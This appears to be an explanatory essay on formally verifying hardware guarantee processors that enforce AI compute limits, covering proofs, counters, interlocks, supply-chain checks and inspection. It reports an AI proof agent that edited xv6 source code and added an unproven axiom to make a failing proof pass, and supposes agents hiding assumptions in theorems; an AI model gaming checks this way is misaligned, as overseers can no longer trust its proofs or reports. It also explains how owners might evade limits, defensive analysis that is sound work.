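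Experts rank formal verification fairly high among AI security priorities, but this only indirectly supports work on kernels and processors. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security by importance. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, one place below tamper-resistant hardware for protecting AI models. The ranking concerned proofs that would stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, such as copying themselves or data out of a secure environment.

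### Where the agents failed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that their agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at finding the right abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents wrote specifications about the individual bytes on disk. These specifications became so long that the proofs stalled until the researchers made the agents reason about files and directories instead.

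When a task was poorly defined, an agent could spend days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then discarded the work and wrote a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. Having other agents review a design before anyone tried to prove it also helped. One agent had been stuck on the disk cache for two days, and after about ten rounds of review it finished the proof in two hours.

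An agent's response to a false theorem is more worrying for a guarantee processor. The agent could not prove that a function for creating files was safe, because another part of xv6 had a bug. On one attempt, it changed xv6's source code so that the proof would work. On another, it added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Neither change got through, because the agent had no permission to alter the official source code and an automatic report listed every axiom behind the main theorem.

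An agent under the same pressure could "prove" the first version of the budget counter, whose 64-bit total wraps round to zero. The proof needs counter + *n* to stay below 2^64. If the agent adds this as an axiom, the rest of the proof is easy and every step passes the checker, but listing the axioms reveals the addition. If the agent instead adds the condition to the theorem as an assumption, it won't appear in that list, and someone has to read the theorem to notice that it covers only about the first 2.6 hours of full-speed work.

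### Proving the wrong statement

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the main objection to relying on AI for this work. A checked proof establishes only that a model of the program meets a written specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, but the recent record supports their objection.

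A theorem in the xv6 project was meant to show that files survive a power failure, but for a time it didn't, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered this only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. The agent had recorded the problem in the project's 165,000 lines of notes, but nobody had read that entry. They later replaced the theorem with a proper one.

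The budget counter allows an even simpler mistake. Suppose someone asks for a proof that "the counter never exceeds the limit", and an agent writes this as

counter ≤ 10^21.

The statement is true of the broken 64-bit version, because no 64-bit number is larger than 1.8 × 10^19. It can be proved in one line, even though the program never refuses a request. The correct theorem is about *G*, the total work actually permitted, which does not appear in the code.

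One defence is to state the theorem about what happens outside the device, such as the requests and permissions on its wires. The specifications of the internal functions then need no careful review, because the overall proof can't be completed if one of them is wrong. In the xv6 project, the meaning of the main theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus the RISC-V model and the binaries. Two or three people can read that much, but nobody could read 1.6 million lines of proof.

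Engineers can also test a specification on programs they know are wrong. If the proof succeeds for the 64-bit counter, the specification is too weak. Hickey required such tests and forbade agents from weakening a statement to prove it. Each theorem also came with a simpler restatement, and Lean checked that the theorem implied it. For the counter, the restatement could be that once the program has permitted 10^21 operations, it refuses every request for one or more. This follows from the theorem about *G*, but not from counter ≤ 10^21, so trying to derive it would expose the mistake.

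Governments that distrust each other could also each write their own specification of the limit and ask for a proof that the two are equivalent. Any difference between the two would produce a concrete case that one version allows and the other forbids. This would not help if both sides forgot the same thing, for instance that the accelerator can also do integer arithmetic.

Faults can also lie outside the part that a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced Lean proofs for "all of the core RV-64 chips" in SP1 Hypercube. These chips are components of a virtual RISC-V machine, not physical silicon. The machine produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in this machine and explains that the proofs had established strong properties of certain parts of it. In another case, the blogger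 at kirancodes.me tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime system, the unverified code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

A proof about the final machine code, like the one for xv6, avoids the runtime problem because it covers every instruction that runs. The lesson from SP1 Hypercube is harder to apply because buyers and diplomats will hear "verified" long before they see a list of what the proof covers.

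### What AI cannot speed up

Hickey designed a chip in a week, but getting the finished chip will take much longer. The shared production run that includes the design closed on 7 September 2026, and delivery is estimated for 12 May 2027, about eight months later. A large manufacturer with its own production run might get chips sooner but would still wait months. If a laboratory then found that a laser or a voltage glitch could defeat the chip's defences, correcting the circuit would mean manufacturing the chip again.

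Replacing the chips already in use takes even longer. Petrie and colleagues estimate that accelerators with integrated guarantee hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones. Counting from the end of 2026, that would be between September 2030 and late 2034.

Using AI to write the proofs would shorten development only if the proofs would otherwise delay it. If a team of 20 designs the guarantee processor and the work divides evenly, which is optimistic, 10 to 40 person-years of design would take six months to two years. A proof effort on the scale of seL4's original one would occupy the same team for another year. If AI wrote all the proofs instantly, it would save at most that year, and less if another team could have written them in parallel.

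The larger benefit is that designers can do proofs they would otherwise have skipped. A team should first verify the parts that can't change after manufacture, which are the processor's circuit and the start-up code in read-only memory. Signed updates can change the kernel, the rule checker and the network software, so their proofs can continue while the factory makes the chips. If the guarantee processor runs on FPGAs, most of its circuit can also change later.

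A retrofit, through either new firmware for existing GPUs or a replacement network controller, would avoid much of the wait for manufacturing. New firmware requires no manufacturing, so when a limit could start would depend mostly on how long it takes to write the software and prove it correct. AI-written proofs would save the most time here. But the circuits of existing GPUs are secret and already built, so outsiders could not verify them and nobody could fix a fault in them.

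## What a usage limit would still rest on

Suppose someone completed all the missing proofs and joined them into one theorem, from the budget counter's rule down to the RTL of the processor that runs the counter. The theorem would guarantee that the counter never permits more than 10^21 *reported* operations on one chip. A limit on the operations the accelerator actually performs would still depend on much else, as following a single request shows.

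An H100 requests permission to perform another 10^15 operations, about half a second of work at full speed. The interlock passes this number to the rule checker, which compares it with the remaining budget, saves the new total and returns "permit". The interlock then allows the operations to run. The theorem covers the comparison, the new total and the order of these steps.

### The reported operation count

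The rule checker cannot determine whether the accelerator will do 10^15 operations or a thousand times as many. Petrie and Aarne assume in their cluster scheme that the interlock can accurately count its own accelerator's operations.

The H100 already has performance counters that track operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls them the weakest option against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and they were meant for debugging. The interlock could instead read the instructions sent to the accelerator, but these show the amount of work only if the accelerator executes them as documented. Power use is hard to falsify without physical changes, but it gives only a rough estimate of the work. If the interlock used several of these sources, an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

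A proof could cover part of this step. For example, someone could prove that a program always calculates an upper bound on the number of operations in a list of instructions. But the proof would have to assume that the accelerator follows its documentation. Removing that assumption would require a proof about the accelerator's circuit, which is secret and far larger than the processor cores that have such proofs.

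A cruder rule that counts running time needs less trust. The counter could add 1.98 × 10^15 operations for every second the accelerator runs, which is the most an H100 can do per second. Idle time would count toward the limit too, but owners would gain nothing by underreporting their work. The rule still needs a true figure for the chip's top speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an untrusted designer could publish false specifications. They suggest comparing the chip with known ones, or scanning it to work out how much it can do per clock cycle and measuring the clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

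### Routes around the interlock

An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with other accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 over the route to the wider network. An interlock in the network controller can directly monitor only the traffic on that last route. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 accelerators by NVLink. If each is as fast as a B200, one rack can perform about 10^25 operations a year without sending any traffic between its accelerators through a network controller.

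The controller could also read the accelerator's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify these reads, because the data passes through several other components on the way. Baker and colleagues write that monitoring all traffic between accelerators would require redesigning or modifying the links, which are proprietary and run at the limit of current technology.

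If the interlock is on the accelerator's own die, formal methods can do more. A model checker could prove that the interlock never passes data without permission, and a connection check like OpenTitan's could show that every wire into the accelerator goes through it. Even if outsiders treat the accelerator as a black box, someone has to inspect all of it to know that no path bypasses the interlock.

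Such a check covers only the wires in the design. It would not reveal a cable or bridge device that the owner adds later, so inspectors would have to look for these, and an enclosure would have to make them hard to attach.

### The stored count and the clock

If the rule checker saves the count in an ordinary memory chip, an owner can copy the chip's contents on the first day and restore them on the sixth, when the budget runs out. Encrypting or signing the data does not prevent this, because the old copy is genuine.

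One solution is storage that can only count upwards, such as fuses on the processor's die that the program can blow but not restore. Baker and colleagues suggest this for counting a chip's signed records of its workloads. For the budget counter, 100 fuses could each stand for 10^19 operations, or about 84 minutes of an H100's time. The program blows a fuse before it permits any work from that slice of the budget, and after a restart it treats every blown fuse as fully spent. If *F* is the number of blown fuses and *G* the total work permitted, the program maintains the invariant

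*G* ≤ *F* × 10^19.

Since *F* cannot exceed 100, *G* never exceeds 10^21, no matter how often the owner cuts the power. The owner can lose up to 1% of the budget in a restart but can never gain any. A proof can cover all of this except the physical facts that a blown fuse stays blown and that the processor reads it correctly.

The clock matters if the counter measures time or if permission depends on a licence that expires. A proof can show that the program refuses work after the expiry date, but not that a quartz crystal vibrates at the right frequency. If an owner makes the clock run at half speed, a three-month licence lasts six months. Counting processor cycles has a different weakness. Petrie and Aarne point out that the count stops while the chip is off, so an owner could secretly save up usage time.

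The device can compare two independent clocks, and each new licence can include a signed date that corrects any drift. If usage is charged by time, counting the accelerator's own clock cycles would be safer, because slowing that clock also slows the work.

### Stopping the accelerator

If the budget runs out and the answer is "refuse", the interlock stops passing data and instructions, but the accelerator may keep running with what it already has. An owner could declare a program as half a second of work but write it to loop for a week on data in the accelerator's memory. No general method can determine from a program's code whether it will ever stop.

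The refusal therefore has to act on the accelerator itself, for instance by cutting its clock or power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block disables a piece of essential logic unless the block keeps receiving authorisation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single protective boundary surrounds them.

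A model checker could prove that each block switches off its output within a fixed number of cycles after authorisation ends. Whether the accelerator can compute anything useful without the disabled logic depends on its secret design. Inspectors can get good evidence on this by withdrawing authorisation from randomly chosen chips in the middle of a job and checking whether their power use drops sharply. This test would reveal an ordinary design error but might miss a backdoor that ignores the stop signal only after a secret trigger.

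### The loaded firmware

All the theorems for the rule checker are about one particular sequence of bytes, so they depend on the start-up code that checks the firmware's signatures. A proof can cover this code, as the xv6 proof does for xv6's boot code.

An inspector who queries the device to learn which firmware it is running relies on that same start-up code for the response. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware could hide its malicious properties, so they suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the first stage. The approved firmware must also stay in place after the query. To check this, they propose repeating the query at random times with a short deadline for the response, or building in a hardware counter that advances on every cycle the device runs without properly signed firmware.

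Even perfect start-up code accepts a malicious update if an attacker steals enough signing keys or enough of the signing parties collude. No proof about the device can exclude this. Outsiders would also find it hard to check afterwards whether it had happened. A party can show that it signed an update by presenting the signature, but according to Petrie and Aarne, it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key to show that it did not sign one.

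### The meaning of the rule

A proof can show that a program follows a rule, but not that the rule serves its purpose. A request may pass every check and still belong to a project that the agreement was meant to prevent. A limit of 10^21 operations per chip, for example, lets an owner with 200,000 chips do twice as much computation as one with 100,000.

A cap on whole workloads is probably closer to what is intended, but it requires a definition of what counts as one workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the training as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. A developer could also train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

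Petrie and Aarne propose a partial solution to split workloads. Data from outside the cluster would have to be either explained to an auditor or held back for months, so that nobody could quickly feed the result of one run into the next. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, the owner could still reach 10^27, but it would take about two and a half years.

The best way to test a rule is to have experts try to defeat it. They can design workloads that obey its text but violate its purpose, and the parties can then amend the rule through a signed update. Even a sensible limit will soon become outdated, because algorithms keep improving and developers need less computation for the same result.

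### From RTL to gates

The theorem covers the design only down to the RTL, and several more steps are needed to make a chip. Synthesis software first turns the RTL into a netlist, which lists the gates and their connections. The software may rearrange the logic to save space or time as long as the function stays the same.

An equivalence checker tests whether it did. In the simplest case, the checker pairs every register in the RTL with one in the netlist. For each pair, let *f*(*x*) be the next value according to the RTL and *g*(*x*) the next value according to the netlist, where *x* stands for all current register values and inputs. A solver then searches for an *x* with

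*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*).

If it finds none for any register or output, and both circuits start in the same state, they behave identically forever, by induction on the clock cycles. This is much easier than comparing a pipeline with an instruction set, because the two circuits have matching registers and do the same things in the same cycles.

The check normally assumes that the chip is not in test mode. Engineers usually add circuits that link the registers into long chains in this mode, so that the factory can set and read each one to find manufacturing faults. Anyone who could use this mode on a finished device could set the count to zero. The manufacturer therefore has to disable it permanently, and inspectors need a way to confirm that it has done so.

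Layout software then places the gates and routes the wires. Other tools reconstruct the circuit from the resulting drawing and compare it with the netlist. They also calculate whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick. The RTL describes the chip's behavior correctly only if they all do, because a late signal makes the register store a wrong value even though the logic is correct.

### From layout to finished chips

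These steps often involve several companies. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how the owner of a design may give the RTL or netlist to an external design house, which produces the layout and sends it to a foundry. The foundry makes the masks used to print each layer. Any of these companies could alter the circuit after the proof is finished.

Design checks can miss deliberate changes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojans and the Problem of Trust in Integrated Circuits* describes a challenge at a 2015 conference in which engineers tried to insert bugs that a high-quality set of formal checks would miss. Malicious changes evaded the checks fairly easily. According to the article, verification usually shows that a chip does what it should, but gives little confidence that the chip does nothing else.

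This is a fair criticism of checking a list of separate properties. It applies less to a result like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex, which would rule out any extra memory operation by the parts of the core it covers. Neither kind of check applies to anything a foundry adds later.

Inspectors can examine a finished chip by removing its layers one by one, photographing each with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout. They can then reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the netlist. The semiconductor industry already uses these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes.

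The procedure destroys the chip and can be slow, since a modern chip has up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer, and scanning only the security block. This is a good reason to keep the guarantee processor small. They still list checking whether a scanned layout matches its RTL as a problem that needs more research.

*ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), proposes moving the check into the factory. The method detects swapped or added masks by comparing three-dimensional images calculated from the layout with images made from measurements taken during production.

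If the foundry changes a mask, every chip made with it has the same fault, so a single good scan of the right area can reveal it. Swapping a few hundred finished chips is harder to detect, because inspectors need a large sample to find even one. A mask change is also hard to keep secret. One person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about it, because the process requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

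*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and concludes that no single one provides enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral organisations to carry them out. A guarantee processor would surely be among the most critical chips.

### An owner who wants the hardware to fail

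Every proof about the counter assumes that the hardware works as the model describes. In an aircraft this is a reasonable assumption, because the owner wants the computer to work, maintains it and replaces faulty parts. Faults occur at random, and few would affect one particular comparison at the moment it matters.

The owner of a limited AI chip may want to cause that fault. They control the power supply, the temperature and everything connected to the device, and they can try again after each failure. If a disturbance makes the counter accept a forbidden request once in a million attempts, an owner who makes one attempt per second will succeed in about 12 days on average. Duplicate circuits help less than they would against random faults, because the owner can look for a disturbance that affects both copies in the same way.

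The device can shut down after a few suspicious events, and a proof can cover that logic. But the sensors that detect an attack are physical, and nobody has a mathematical model of everything a person can do to a chip.

The published evidence on enclosures is mixed. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

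A state may also have helped to design or manufacture the device. It could then introduce a weakness that only it knows about, for example an enclosure that fails to detect one type of laser. Because the weakness would be part of the design, comparing the finished device with the design would not reveal it.

### The dispute over on-chip security

Davidad argues that in software, unlike in hardware, "the defender just wins" once both sides are as capable as possible, because a finished proof leaves the attacker no bug to exploit. He cites DARPA's HACMS programme as the demonstration and expects AI to make such proofs much easier to produce.

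He is less sure about physical and electromagnetic attacks but thinks designers can defend against them too. Any device has a surface, and signals weaken with distance, so designers should be able to list every way in or out and block each one with sensors and masking noise. If an owner cuts the device open anyway, the tamper response should make it useless.

The software half of this argument is sound in principle, but it goes further than a six-week trial can support and applies only to faults that the specification rules out. The physical half is a reason for optimism but isn't proof, since a list of possible attacks may omit one nobody has thought of.

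Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about security features built into AI chips. Without a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips, they expect these features to have "irreparable design flaws" that let owners bypass them. Manufacturers put speed before security, the verifying state may not trust the supplier, and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

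The track record supports Baker and colleagues. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level certificate. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and secure start-up technologies. However, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a major effort may succeed over a longer period and that existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

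Much of the apparent disagreement arises because they are discussing different systems. Davidad means software written and proved correct for the purpose, whereas Baker and colleagues are judging features that companies added to very complex commercial chips. Baker and colleagues also recommend simple, open and mutually vetted designs, and list formal verification among the ways to test them. Proofs could remove many of the design flaws they expect, but would not protect against a dishonest supplier or an owner who can physically attack the chip in a laboratory.

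The two sides differ more on where to put the guarantee processor. Davidad expects future accelerators to include it on the same die. Petrie and Aarne see this as a way to protect it from tampering and to prevent anyone from diverting accelerators before it is added. But with a shared die, a flaw in the guarantee processor's circuit could require replacing the whole accelerator.

### Separate verification devices

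To avoid this problem, Baker and colleagues suggest checking AI chips with separate devices, such as network taps and power sensors. Trusted computers would then compare the readings with what the owner declared. These devices could be simple, come from suppliers that both sides trust, and work with chips already in use. If one turns out to be flawed, the parties can replace it without discarding the AI chip.

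Baker and colleagues count the 2025 version of flexHEG, which has its interlock in the network controller, as an off-chip design. They present separate devices as one of several independent layers, which also include on-chip features, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

The main drawback is imprecision, because an outside device has to infer what the chip is doing. Suppose 100,000 H100s run at full speed for a year, and the sensors can't account for 5% of their work. That 5% is about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times Petrie and Aarne's example cap for a single workload. Narrow error margins might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

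A separate device would be easier to formally verify, since it can be small and open. But a power meter can only report a violation, so enforcing a limit would still require a way to stop the accelerator.

### Tamper evidence and inspection

Another reply to the pessimists is that the hardware does not have to withstand every attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right standard is whether tampering leaves evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. A state may be able to open and modify a chip in a specialised laboratory, but modifying thousands of chips without leaving traces is much harder.

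Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that repeatedly checking millions of chips in detail is infeasible. Inspectors could instead check a data centre's hardware once at the beginning, then return for repairs, suspicious events and random samples.

A random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and wants to perform an extra 10^26 operations in a year. This requires removing the limit from about 1,600 chips, or 1.6% of the total. If inspectors examine *m* randomly chosen chips and always recognise tampering, the probability that they miss every modified one is about

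(1 − 0.016)^*m*.

For *m* = 300 this is less than 1%. If the inspectors recognise tampering only half the time, it rises to about 9%. The calculation assumes that the owner cannot hide the modified chips or swap them before the inspectors arrive.

Repairs make inspection harder. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If each repair means opening a sealed enclosure, either somebody has to supervise it or the owner needs enough spare chips to leave the broken ones inside.

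Tamper evidence cannot stop a state that openly abandons the agreement. How long the limit holds then depends on how many chips the state can free per day. If it physically attacked ten chips a day, it would need more than five months to free 1,600. A software flaw could free them all at once, and proofs are best suited to preventing that.
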